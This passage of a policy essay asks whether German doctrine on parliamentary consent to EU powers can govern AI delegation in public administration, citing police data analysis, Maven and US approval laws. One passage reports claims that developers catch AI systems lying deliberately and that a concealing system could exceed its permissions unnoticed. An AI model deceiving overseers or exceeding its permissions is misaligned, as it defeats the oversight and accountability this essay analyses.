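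The study covers one company's customers, and the data on experience come from a product that people use mostly for programming. A programmer who stops approving each command can still discard the result, but a citizen can't discard an agent's rejection of their claim, and neither data set includes anyone in that position. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that the potential for disempowerment in people's conversations with AI assistants rose over time, though the cause is uncertain. It suggests that teams of people and AI may displace purely human teams before autonomous agents do. If so, a person would remain formally in charge of each decision for much of the process.

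### Police data analysis in Germany

In 2017 the police in the German state of Hesse began using Gotham, a data-analysis platform made by the US company Palantir, under the name hessenDATA. It connects databases the police already hold, so an officer can search for links between people, addresses, phones and vehicles in one step. The state government introduced it without a specific law authorizing it. The state parliament passed one in the summer of 2018, as part of a wider expansion of police powers, according to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. This civil liberties group then challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019 but never used such software.

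On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional. The headnotes of *Automated data analysis* (2023) state that automated analysis of data the police have already collected interferes again with the rights of everyone whose data it uses. Combining files can reveal things that no single file contains. How serious the interference is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis, and the two laws did not sufficiently limit either. For seriously intrusive analysis, the court required at least an identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as a person's life. It voided Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, which Hesse did that summer.

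The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) also held, under its essential-matters doctrine, that parliament may leave technical details to the police. But parliament must ensure that the police set out the criteria for an analysis in general rules, document them reliably and publish them. A later change to the method should then at least be visible.

Other states went ahead. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's own system on the day of the judgment. Bavaria had already signed a contract with Palantir, drafted so that other German police forces could buy the software without a new tender.

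| State | Contract or first use | Specific law |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 2017 | 2018 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2020 | 2022 |
| Bavaria | 2022 | 2024 |
| Baden-Württemberg | March 2025 | November 2025 |

All four states committed themselves to the software before their parliaments had specifically authorised it. In Baden-Württemberg, the police signed a five-year contract worth about €25 million months before the vote on the law, so members knew that a refusal would waste much of the money. Most AI systems are never put to a parliamentary vote. These four parliaments did vote, but the executive had largely made the decision by then.

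Critics also doubt that the votes set real limits. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that legislatures have made little use of the court's detailed advice on how to make data analysis less intrusive, especially by restricting which data it includes. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, thinks the serious interference begins before any analysis, when the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. The laws do not restrict whose data may enter the pool or how long it stays there, and Botta considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte has challenged the laws of North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria in Karlsruhe.

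The federal government now wants similar powers. Its bills would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, as Rohrbach (2026) describes in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, examines a further bill that would allow automated analysis and biometric searches in criminal investigations. He objects that the thresholds are too low and that the bill does not require a judge's approval. In October 2026 the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal powers as planned. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, notes that such tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. This imposes duties on the supplier and the police but gives parliament no vote.

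Even a parliament that wants to supervise the software may find it hard. Ministers answer to parliament for what the police do, but Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that this accountability is empty if they don't know enough about how their own software works. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026) sees power moving from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies.

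Interior ministers reply that the police need these tools to prevent serious crime. Herbert Reul, the minister in North Rhine-Westphalia, called it "insane" to do without modern technology, but he also wants a European alternative to Palantir (Schalamon, 2026, *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software*). Hesse's licence is due to run out in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). This gives the state a real occasion to reconsider, although the date comes from a contract and not from a law. By then, Hesse's police will have used the software for ten years, and without a replacement they would lose a tool they use in murder and child abuse cases.

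### From labelling video to finding targets

The US military's Maven system grew further with less legislative involvement. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven by memorandum in April 2017. Its first task was to label objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines video with satellite images and other data and helps officers pass a possible target to a unit that can strike it. In February 2024 a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for that month's airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.

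Executive officials approved each expansion. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of the project in 2023 and made it a permanent part of the agency's budget. Military commanders adopted it for targeting. The Army signed a $480 million contract for the Smart System in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million a year later. Congress voted on defence budgets throughout and could have attached conditions, but it does not appear to have voted separately on the move from labelling video to supporting strikes.

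The Pentagon requires senior officials to review certain weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Maven does not trigger this review, because a person still decides whether to strike.

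## How far does the comparison between EU powers and AI delegation hold?

The comparison holds well for how a delegation grows, but much less well for who receives the power. A ministry can widen an AI system's role far more easily than governments can use a passerelle. But the ministry remains legally responsible for what the system does, and parliament can forbid the system by ordinary statute. Applied to AI, the German court's reasoning would run as follows:

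1. A legislature's consent to a delegation covers only what it could foresee at the time.
2. The delegation can widen afterwards without fresh consent.
3. Those who widen it give up control that belongs to voters.
4. Small steps add up to something that is hard to reverse.
5. Therefore the legislature must approve the steps.

It follows from the premises that a legislature needs some safeguard, but not that it must vote on every step. The Federal Constitutional Court did not require that even for the Union. In paragraph 243 of the Lisbon judgment, it required a statute for any change in the wording of the treaties but accepted that the Union's institutions would interpret their existing powers broadly. AI delegation mostly grows without any change of wording, so it looks more like the growth that the court required Germany to tolerate.

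There are two replies to this. First, a broad reading of an EU power still needs the Council's approval, and a government can challenge it in court, whereas a caseworker who stops reading the files needs nobody's agreement. Second, the court tolerated generous readings because the Basic Law commits Germany to European integration, and the Basic Law contains no similar commitment to automation. The University of Würzburg's *Digital transformation and the democratic constitutional order* describes a research project on whether such a commitment could develop, since citizens increasingly expect the fast public services that machine learning might provide. If it did, parliaments would have to justify restricting AI as well as allowing it.

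### The nearest legal scholarship

Few legal scholars have drawn this comparison, and none appears to have applied the responsibility for integration to AI. Hofmann (2024) comes closest, asking whether EU law on delegation can govern "cyber delegation", his term for giving decision-making powers to automated systems. He draws on *Meroni*, a 1958 case in which the Court of Justice limited the discretion that the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community could pass to a private company. Under the resulting doctrine, a public body must also supervise whoever exercises its powers. Hofmann also relies on Article 290 TFEU, the rule on delegated acts, and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows limits on rights only where the law provides for them. He concludes that legislation must set the essential criteria for an automated decision and may not leave an AI tool to balance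 basic values.

He also finds duties that continue after delegation. In a 2020 case on automated analysis of communications data, the Court required regular re-examination of the criteria and databases. But administrators and judges carry out the reviews he describes, not parliaments. For instance, the EU agency eu-LISA must check at least monthly how well a contractor's system matches fingerprints and faces at the Union's borders. Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, likewise describes a turn to oversight throughout an AI system's life cycle. This work supports continuing control of AI, but not the claim that a legislature has to exercise it by voting.

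### Could parliament have foreseen the growth?

The growth of an AI delegation is harder to foresee than the changes the passerelles might bring to the Union. The Bundestag could see which subjects might move to majority voting when it approved the Lisbon Treaty. Hesse's parliament, however, passed its law on police data analysis in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, the Hessian police used only an ordinary algorithm, but the law's wording would also have allowed AI. In 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court therefore set its standards as though the police would use AI. In effect, the court judged the law by the widest use its wording allowed, much as it had judged the treaty clauses in 2009.

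However, a legislature can draft the law so that the growth of an AI delegation is more predictable. The Federal Constitutional Court gives the example of a limit on how many matching steps the software may perform without further human intervention. Since parliament may leave technical details to the police, an update that runs the same search faster needs no new consent. An update that starts to rate how dangerous individual people are does need it, because the court considers such ratings a particularly serious interference with their rights. Parliament has to foresee the kinds of effect it is authorising, but not every new model.

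### Does the system enlarge its own remit?

The court's fear of *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* concerned institutions with their own staff, budgets and political aims. An AI system holds no office and has no legal personality. The fear would apply directly only if AI systems extended their own powers.

Some systems do change how they perform a task. The Federal Constitutional Court warned that self-learning software can refine the profiles police officers use, or create new ones, and can become so detached from its original programming that state oversight is impossible. In 2022 the Court of Justice went further in a case about Belgium's use of air passenger data. It held that where the law requires predetermined criteria, authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change those criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. Hofmann reads this as a ban on systems that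 people cannot review, not on machine learning as such, and thinks the remark may not have been necessary to the decision. Even so, a system that changes its criteria for selecting passengers has not given itself a new task.

The evidence so far shows people widening the task, as they did with the German police software, Maven and Anthropic's programming agent.

This could change as agents become more capable. Prospect reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting very rapid AI progress, has said developers are catching AI systems in deliberate lies. A system that concealed its actions could exceed its permissions without any official noticing. But this would breach the delegation, so it would be closer to an ultra vires act than to a passerelle, and a parliament could not prevent it by voting on what the permissions should be.

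The supplier is the better counterpart to the Union's institutions. A software company has legal personality and its own interests, earns more when customers use its product more widely, and usually knows more about the product than they do. Hofmann cites Oriol Mir's finding that eu-LISA would not get access to the data used to train its contractor's matching algorithms, so it could not check the algorithms for bias.

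The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a doctrine of American constitutional law under which the government may enlist private actors but may not give them unsupervised governmental authority. The doctrine would presumably stop a company from deciding benefit claims on its own. But an agency that buys software and keeps an official formally in charge can say that it supervises the software, so the doctrine is least useful when that official has stopped checking.

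### Who remains responsible?

Other governments can outvote Germany in the Council and pass a law that no German minister agreed to. But when an AI system rejects a benefit claim, the rejection is still a German authority's decision, and the claimant can take that authority to court. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, stress that the legal requirements for public decisions continue to apply however fast the technology develops.

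Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, accepts that automation can be a de facto delegation but rejects the idea that responsibility moves to the machine. Delegating a task to AI changes how responsibility is divided among the people who design, deploy and oversee the system. Carnat also criticises scholars who apply principal-agent theories to AI, because lawyers and economists developed those theories for human agents.

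The most important difference between the two cases is that parliament keeps all its legal powers when a ministry introduces an AI system. It can still question the minister, cut the budget or change the law. After a passerelle, by contrast, the Bundestag can no longer secure a veto by instructing its own government.

But legal responsibility is of limited use to voters who can't see who decided what. In paragraph 247 of the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court worried that shared government makes decisions harder to attribute, so citizens lose the recognisable lines of responsibility that guide their votes. AI can make decisions harder to attribute even within a single office. Carnat cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, which found a stable pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes the reasoning, and the judge revises it. The judge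 is still responsible for the judgment, but readers can't tell which of the reasons led to the decision.

The two cases also differ in who loses control when the delegation widens. A minister who agrees to a passerelle gives up a veto, which is some reason to hesitate. An interior minister who buys police software gains power over citizens and loses little, at least at first. Parliament and citizens lose control instead, mostly because they understand less of what the police do. The executive therefore has even less reason to hold back than it does in Brussels, which strengthens the case for a legislative check.

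### Automation in private companies

Much AI delegation transfers no public power. A bank that lets software decide on loans, or a newspaper that lets it choose headlines, is delegating decisions that voters never controlled. Parliament can regulate both, but it would have to justify a right to approve each step by the harm involved, not by a duty to protect powers that voters entrusted to it. This is a serious gap in the analogy, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence through the economy and culture as well as through the state.

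The line is less clear where a law pushes companies to automate. An EU copyright directive makes online platforms liable for what their users upload. Large platforms can't check millions of uploads by hand, so they use filters, which in practice determine the balance between copyright and free expression. The Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to the rule in 2022 but, as Hofmann explains, held that the legislation itself must set clear and precise limits, and that the need for them is "all the greater" where the interference with rights is automated. The legislature had in effect delegated a public decision to private software, and the Court treated the legislature as responsible for the terms of that delegation.

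### No single moment to vote no

Germany's representative can stop a passerelle by voting no at a single meeting, but AI delegation has no equivalent moment. Some steps involve a contract or a budget item, while others involve only a software setting or a change of habit.

Judges in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India have used ChatGPT for tasks such as researching insurance cover for autism therapy and calculating child support, according to work that Carnat cites. They had no established rules for doing so. A judge can open a chatbot in a browser, so no ministry had to buy anything, and no parliament had a proposal it could reject.

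Using a passerelle also requires all 27 governments to agree, whereas each office can delegate to AI on its own, even if others refuse. The premise that a delegation can widen without fresh consent therefore fits AI much better than it fits the clauses for which the German court devised parliament's duty.

Software also differs from a treaty in that changes to it often leave no published text. Hofmann argues that code can serve the same function as administrative rules, since it turns a statute's general terms into steps for deciding individual cases. He draws on a 2009 ruling that the EU could not enforce an unpublished list of items banned from aircraft cabins against a passenger stopped for carrying tennis rackets. Because people must be able to find out which rules limit their freedom, Hofmann doubts that it is enough to certify secret code against technical standards that are hard to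 obtain.

When legislatures do get a text to vote on, authorities are often already using the AI it covers. In 2026 Austria's government proposed to expressly authorise AI in public administration. *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger 2026), a submission for the digital rights group epicenter.works, welcomes a legal framework in principle but notes that authorities already use such systems. A bill in Hesse's state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, states that the police and tax authorities use AI that is not always subject to democratic control, and that technology has clearly overtaken regulation. The bill's supporters had an interest in making the gap look wide, but the order, with use before legislation, was the same as for the police software.

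### Leaving the Union and leaving a system

A member state can leave the EU by giving notice under Article 50 TEU. Its membership ends after two years, unless an exit agreement takes effect earlier or all the states agree to extend the period. Under the Lisbon judgment, neither the Union nor the other states may prevent Germany from leaving. But a state can't use Article 50 to regain one veto while remaining a member.

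The law makes it much easier to give up an AI system than to take back a power from the EU. Parliament can ban one AI system by a simple majority, without giving up the others or needing another country's agreement. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, and the government did not appeal. SyRI only supplied leads to human investigators, so they could continue their work without it.

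The practical difficulties may be greater, since an authority needs either staff who can do the work or another supplier. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, lists sunk costs as one of the risks of digital administration and reversibility as one of the standards for judging it. These standards go back to David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and that people depend on it by the time those effects are clear.

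Leaving the EU also takes skills. Britain had left trade negotiations to the Commission since 1973, and in 2017 it hired a former New Zealand trade diplomat as its chief negotiator. It could do this because other countries still had people who knew the work. If every welfare office in Europe automated at the same time, none of them could hire experienced caseworkers from another. The EU has no real parallel to this kind of irreversibility, which would arise only where automation is nearly complete.

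Politics can also prevent a legislature from taking a power back. Diedrich (2026) examines this "retrieval problem" and its ratchet effect in the United States, where the president's veto can keep Congress from recovering a delegated power, as with national emergencies. A German government has no such veto, so a majority of the Bundestag could withdraw an AI system that a federal ministry wanted to keep, if it was willing to defy its own government and pay for the replacement. The claim that small steps become hard to reverse is therefore weak for a tool like SyRI, but strong where the staff who used to do the work have left and only one company can do it.

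### How fast would a legislature have to act?

Forecasts of AI's effects differ so widely that they imply different tasks for a parliament. Kokotajlo's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research by 2027 and reaching superhuman ability soon afterwards. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. They criticise those who expect superintelligence to remove these bottlenecks, including, they say, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics.

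They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, on which AI has improved rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Government work includes both kinds of task. A finding that a claimant's income is below a legal limit is easy to check, but a judgment that a child is safe at home is not. So even on their view, a benefits office could automate quickly while a child protection service changed slowly.

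German policing supports the slower forecast. Eight years after Hesse's police began using Palantir's software, only three of the other 15 states had followed, probably in part because of legal challenges and distrust of an American supplier. Kapoor and colleagues have this sort of bottleneck in mind. It also fits the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags far behind invention where mistakes are dangerous.

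Other figures suggest that there is less time. If the number of AI uses listed by US federal agencies kept growing at the 69% that Brookings found for 2025, it would grow about eightfold over a four-year parliamentary term (1.69⁴ ≈ 8.2). Part of this growth reflects better reporting, and society may not change as much as the list grows. But a parliament that had to approve each use would still have to consider everything on the list.

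If the fastest forecasts are right, parliaments could hardly vote on each step. The German parliament needed up to six months to authorise a vote on sanctions offences, and suppliers can replace a model several times in that period. Kapoor and colleagues forecast change slow enough for parliaments to vote, but they warn against slowing it merely to preserve existing institutions, which they think need serious reform.

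Slow adoption did not help the German state parliaments much. Baden-Württemberg had years to watch Hesse, but its police signed their contract before parliament voted, and the law did not require them to wait.

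## What would a duty of continuing approval for AI require, and would it work?

A duty of continuing approval could work if it covered a few large changes in what AI decides about people, and if each system stayed at its last approved level until the legislature voted. A duty to vote on every tool would probably fail. San Francisco introduced such a duty for surveillance technology in 2019. Five years later, city departments were still using 31 older technologies without an approved policy, according to the San Francisco Office of the Controller's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025).

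### From the German Act to a law on AI

Germany's Responsibility for Integration Act (*Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*) has most of the parts that a law requiring continuing approval for AI would need.

| Part | German Act | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Named treaty clauses | A new purpose, a new source of personal data, a new kind of effect on people, a set rise in cases decided without human reading, or the loss of the last staff who can do the work |
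| Form of approval | Statute or resolution, depending on the clause | Statute for a new interference with rights, resolution for wider use under an existing statute |
| If parliament does nothing | Germany votes no | The system stays at its last approved level |
| Written explanation | Within two weeks of forwarding a proposal | Before the vote, and before the agency signs a contract |
| Minority right | A quarter of the Bundestag can force a subsidiarity action | A quarter of members can ask a court whether a change needed a vote |
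| Expiry | None | Approval ends after four years unless the legislature votes to renew it |
| Way back | None | Staff do a sample of the work without the system every year |

An expiry date would make little sense in the German Act, because Germany cannot recover a veto on its own. For AI, an expiry date gives the legislature a real choice only if staff can still do the work themselves. A yearly trial of doing the work by hand would keep some staff in practice and show members how much slower it is. California's prison department already trains selected employees to calculate one of its automated risk scores manually.

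The explanation has to come before the contract because, in the case of German police software, four state parliaments voted only after the police had committed themselves.

German law already has part of the trigger for such a duty. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in *Germany* (2026). That provision can be a ministry's regulation, so parliament need not vote on it. Authorities have barely used full automation so far, and the law places few limits on software that only advises. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a July 2026 reform, rewrote the Act's rules on electronic communication but left section 35a unchanged.

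### Six steps of 12 points

The rule on cases decided without human reading is the hardest to draft. A hypothetical benefits agency handles a million claims a year, and at first a caseworker reads every one. The agency then lets software decide some claims without anyone reading them, and raises the share decided this way from 0 to 72% in six steps of 12 percentage points. One possible law requires a vote if a single step adds at least 20 points. Another requires a vote if the share has risen by at least 20 points since the last vote, or since the start if there has been none.

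| Step | Share without human reading | Rise since last vote | Vote under the single-step rule? | Vote under the cumulative rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 points | No | No |
| 2 | 24% | 24 points | No | Yes |
| 3 | 36% | 12 points | No | No |
| 4 | 48% | 24 points | No | Yes |
| 5 | 60% | 12 points | No | No |
| 6 | 72% | 24 points | No | Yes |

The single-step rule never applies, although software ends up deciding 720,000 claims a year. The cumulative rule applies when software's share of claims reaches 24, 48 and 72%. The table assumes that the legislature agrees each time. If it refuses at the second step, the share stays at 12%.

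Under the cumulative rule, the agency can never get 20 points ahead of the level the legislature last approved. Still, 12% of a million claims is 120,000 people, so a legislature might want a lower threshold for rejections than for payments.

The agency can escape even this rule by redefining "human reading". Suppose that after the first step, the software writes a three-line summary of each claim in a certain group, and a caseworker clicks a button to confirm the proposed decision. The agency records these claims as read, and over the next five steps it moves 60% of all claims to this procedure. The official share without human reading is still 12%, so no vote takes place, although caseworkers open only 28% of the files.

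To prevent this, the statute would have to define "reading" and treat any change in the definition as a trigger. An auditor could also compare the agency's figures with its staffing. If the agency reports that people read 880,000 claims a year but employs 20 caseworkers, each working 1,600 hours, those caseworkers have about two minutes per claim.

### Do reviewers use their judgement?

Many laws rely on a human reviewer where this scheme would require a vote, and the evidence on such reviewers is mixed. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100.

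By contrast, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that people who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow risk scores that a technical fault had made incorrect than to follow correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The screeners had other information about the family, which the caseworker with a three-line summary lacks.

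A low rate of disagreement can mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking. Auditors can tell the difference by planting claims with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with a planted command failed such a test.

Such tests would also help enforce rules that depend on how heavily officials rely on software, like the one set by the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores.

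Sometimes the reviewer has no power to overrule the system. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a score from 1 to 5 that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. A score of 5 excludes the prisoner from the state's community re-entry programmes. The prison department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes it has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

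### How New York dropped its approval rule

New York came close to requiring legislative approval for government AI. An early version of the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) would have barred state agencies from buying or using automated systems in public benefits, or in anything that materially affects people's rights or welfare, unless the use was "specifically authorized in law". Agencies would also have had to assess each system every two years and before any material change.

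The version that the New York State Senate passed in June 2024 replaced authorisation in law with "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained in it and have the authority to change its decisions. The definition did not specify what they had to look at, so the invented agency's caseworkers could have met it while confirming summaries. The bill required agencies to send their assessments to legislative leaders 30 days before using a system, but it did not require a vote.

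Even these rules never took effect. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reports in *New York's LOADinG Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2024 and the legislature repealed its review and assessment rules in February 2025. The legislature restored a version of the rules that December, then repealed that version in February 2026. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated both repeals in private.

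The law's job protections survived and now cover most public employers in the state. An agency may not give an AI system work that its employees currently do. This ban limits the loss of skilled staff more directly than an assessment would, but it does not cover simple rule-based software. The framework expires on 1 July 2028, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026). If the legislature does nothing, the limit on AI will lapse and the AI systems will remain, which is the opposite of the German default.

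| Law or bill | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A legal provision for fully automated decisions | In force |
| New York, LOADinG Act as amended | An inventory of AI systems, disclosure of hiring and personnel tools, job protections | In force; job protections expire in July 2028 |
| California, Assembly Bill 302 | Annual report to the legislature on high-risk systems | In force; second report published in June 2026 |
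| California, Senate Bill 1248 | No decisions by state employees based solely on an automated system | Failed in May 2026 |
| San Francisco, surveillance ordinance | Approval of a policy for each technology | In force; changed in 2024 to exempt much police use and halve the reporting |
| Austin, TRUST Act | City council approval of surveillance tools | Introduced |

California's Senate Bill 1248 died in the appropriations process, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Stateside's *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance* links the Austin proposal to a dispute over a security contract for city parks. Councillors in that dispute wanted to know how the city checks a supplier's terms and settings before deploying the technology. None of these measures combines prior legislative approval with an expiry date and a cumulative trigger.

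### How many votes could a legislature hold?

San Francisco's ordinance is the best test of requiring a vote on every technology. The city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, has to approve a use policy for each one. It adopted the first in July 2021 and had 53 in place by August 2024, or about 1.4 a month. At that rate, the 31 technologies still without a policy would take almost two more years, and the roughly 3,600 AI uses on the US federal list would take more than 200. A national legislature has more staff than a city's, but the Bundestag passed only 547 laws in its 2017–2021 term.

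Money was part of the problem, since the city assigned only one full-time employee to administer the ordinance. The procedure was also the same for every technology, so a device that anonymously counts park visitors needed the same approval as a drone capable of facial recognition. San Jose sorts proposals by risk and sends only the high-risk ones to its city council. San Francisco's auditors recommended a similar system, but the Board of Supervisors refused, saying that the city's technology committee already considered risk in practice.

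The default made the delay worse because departments could keep using a technology they already had until the Board approved or rejected a policy for it, so they lost nothing by waiting. The police owned 22 of the 31 technologies without a policy. The digital rights group EFF recommends a model with the German default, under which the use of a technology must stop if the council does not approve it.

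A duty confined to high-stakes systems would need far fewer votes. California's agencies reported using six high-risk systems, which would mean one or two renewal votes a year if approvals expired after four years. If the true number were ten times as high, there would be 15 a year, plus votes on new systems and large expansions. A parliament could manage that. *Surveillance Technology*, from the City of Davis, California, lists 11 police technologies the city might use, and the city council decides on renewals every year.

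### Would members ever refuse?

City councils have sometimes made a difference. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group Restore the Fourth, reports that police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew requests to use licence plate readers and video-analysis software after councillors objected. A count of rejected proposals would leave out these requests because they never reached a vote.

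In Seattle, by contrast, the council approved police cameras as a pilot project in 2024, and the city's ordinance provided for a decision at the end on whether to continue, change or stop it. The council approved an expansion the next year, although the city's civil rights office advised against it, according to The Urbanist. The Urbanist also reports that the pilot could not have caused a recent fall in crime, because the timing did not fit. The camera footage now goes to a centre that combines it with emergency calls, officers' locations and data from licence plate readers, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025).

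A parliamentary majority has even more reason than a city council to approve what its own government wants. The minority's right to go to court helps only if the government avoids a vote, since judges would not overturn parliament's decision either way because they disagreed with it. The opposition can still use the debate and a recorded vote to make the majority answer for the decision. The German court expected no more than that from a vote, and it may not be enough for people harmed by a system that most voters like.

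Members need usable figures, but they do not need to understand how a model works. San Francisco's fire department reported only that its drones had "been used according to policy". San Jose's annual report on gunshot sensors gave the number of real and false alarms. By my calculation from these figures, false alarms fell from about a third of alerts in the first part of 2023 to 6% in the second.

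 A councillor can judge a system on numbers like these without any technical training.

A few votes on large changes would also let members judge whole plans. Users of Anthropic's programming agent judged whole plans more critically than single actions.

### Delay where AI helps

The Manhattan Institute argues that New York's restrictions deprive the public of better services. It cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents 14% more productive on average, and a British trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. The British figure is self-reported, but a six-month delay in speeding up benefits processing would still hurt people waiting for money.

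Most of these gains come from tools that search, summarise and draft, which would need no vote under the scheme above unless they replaced human reading. Where a vote is needed, the legislature could allow a limited trial first, but the trial has to end automatically. Since a 2024 referendum, San Francisco's police may try out a new technology for a year before they propose a policy, and may then keep using it until the Board decides, so a trial can continue indefinitely if the Board delays.

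Speed can also do harm. A fraud detection system used by California's employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020, KPBS reports. A vote beforehand might not have prevented this, but a limit on the share of claims that software could suspend would have reduced the damage.

### Tools that the law does not cover

Agencies can avoid a vote by classifying a system as something else. In California, each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the legal definition of high-risk. In 2025 the state's agencies reported no high-risk systems, although CalMatters (2025) pointed to several known examples. A year later, after the technology department had questioned them more closely, they reported six. Six other agencies first reported a system and then decided that it did not meet the definition.

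General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. California's inventory omits Poppy, an assistant that state employees can use to draft documents, research policy and build their own AI tools. None of these uses is a high-risk decision in itself, but a caseworker could use the same assistant to assess a claim. A duty would have to apply to the task, whichever software is used.

Exemptions create further gaps. San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff have exempted 48 technologies between them by certifying that the ordinance would obstruct their work. The Belfer Center's *everything local surveillance laws are missing one post* found only four jurisdictions whose laws covered every department without exceptions for certain law enforcement technologies and investigations. An agency that wants to avoid a vote also has an incentive to buy technology the law doesn't cover, just as the Commission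 has an incentive to choose Article 114 over the flexibility clause. An independent body should therefore decide what the duty covers, and its decisions should be open to appeal in court.

### Other ways to control the same systems

Legislative approval has to compete with controls that are cheaper or faster.

| Control | Can it stop a change beforehand? | Can it catch small steps? | Main weakness |
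|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval | Yes, if refusal is the default | Yes, with a cumulative trigger | Few votes are possible, and majorities support their own executive |
| Executive rules with audits | Yes | Yes, if agencies keep good records | The executive can change its own rules |
| Independent regulator | Yes, if it has a veto | Yes, if it can inspect systems | Voters cannot remove it |
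| Courts | Sometimes | Rarely, because they decide single cases | Slow, and someone has to sue |
| Public register | No | Yes, if it records every change | Agencies can leave systems out |

Executive rules can change as quickly as the software, which is their main advantage. But this also let the US government quickly narrow its definition of high-impact AI by memorandum. Audits make such rules more credible but not binding. San Francisco's auditors documented the ordinance's failures in detail, but the Board of Supervisors rejected their main recommendation.

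A regulator with technical staff is better than a parliament at checking error rates and planting test cases. San Jose's privacy office, part of the city administration, had four full-time employees and one part-time, and checked access logs to see whether the police were following their own rules. A fully independent regulator could do the same with less pressure from the departments it inspects. But it has no mandate from voters to decide how much of the welfare system should be run by software, and a government can weaken it by cutting its budget.

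Courts can protect people whom the majority is willing to ignore. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the job centres' profiling system in 2018 because parliament had left rules on the use of personal data to a ministry. By then the system had been running for four years. In San Francisco, an advocacy group complained in June 2023 about missing policies and sued in July 2024, five years after the ordinance passed.

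Registers are the cheapest control and the easiest to combine with the others. The cumulative rule depends on one, because measuring the increase since the last vote requires a record of each step. California's inventory describes each system's function and safeguards but does not track the share of cases the software decides.
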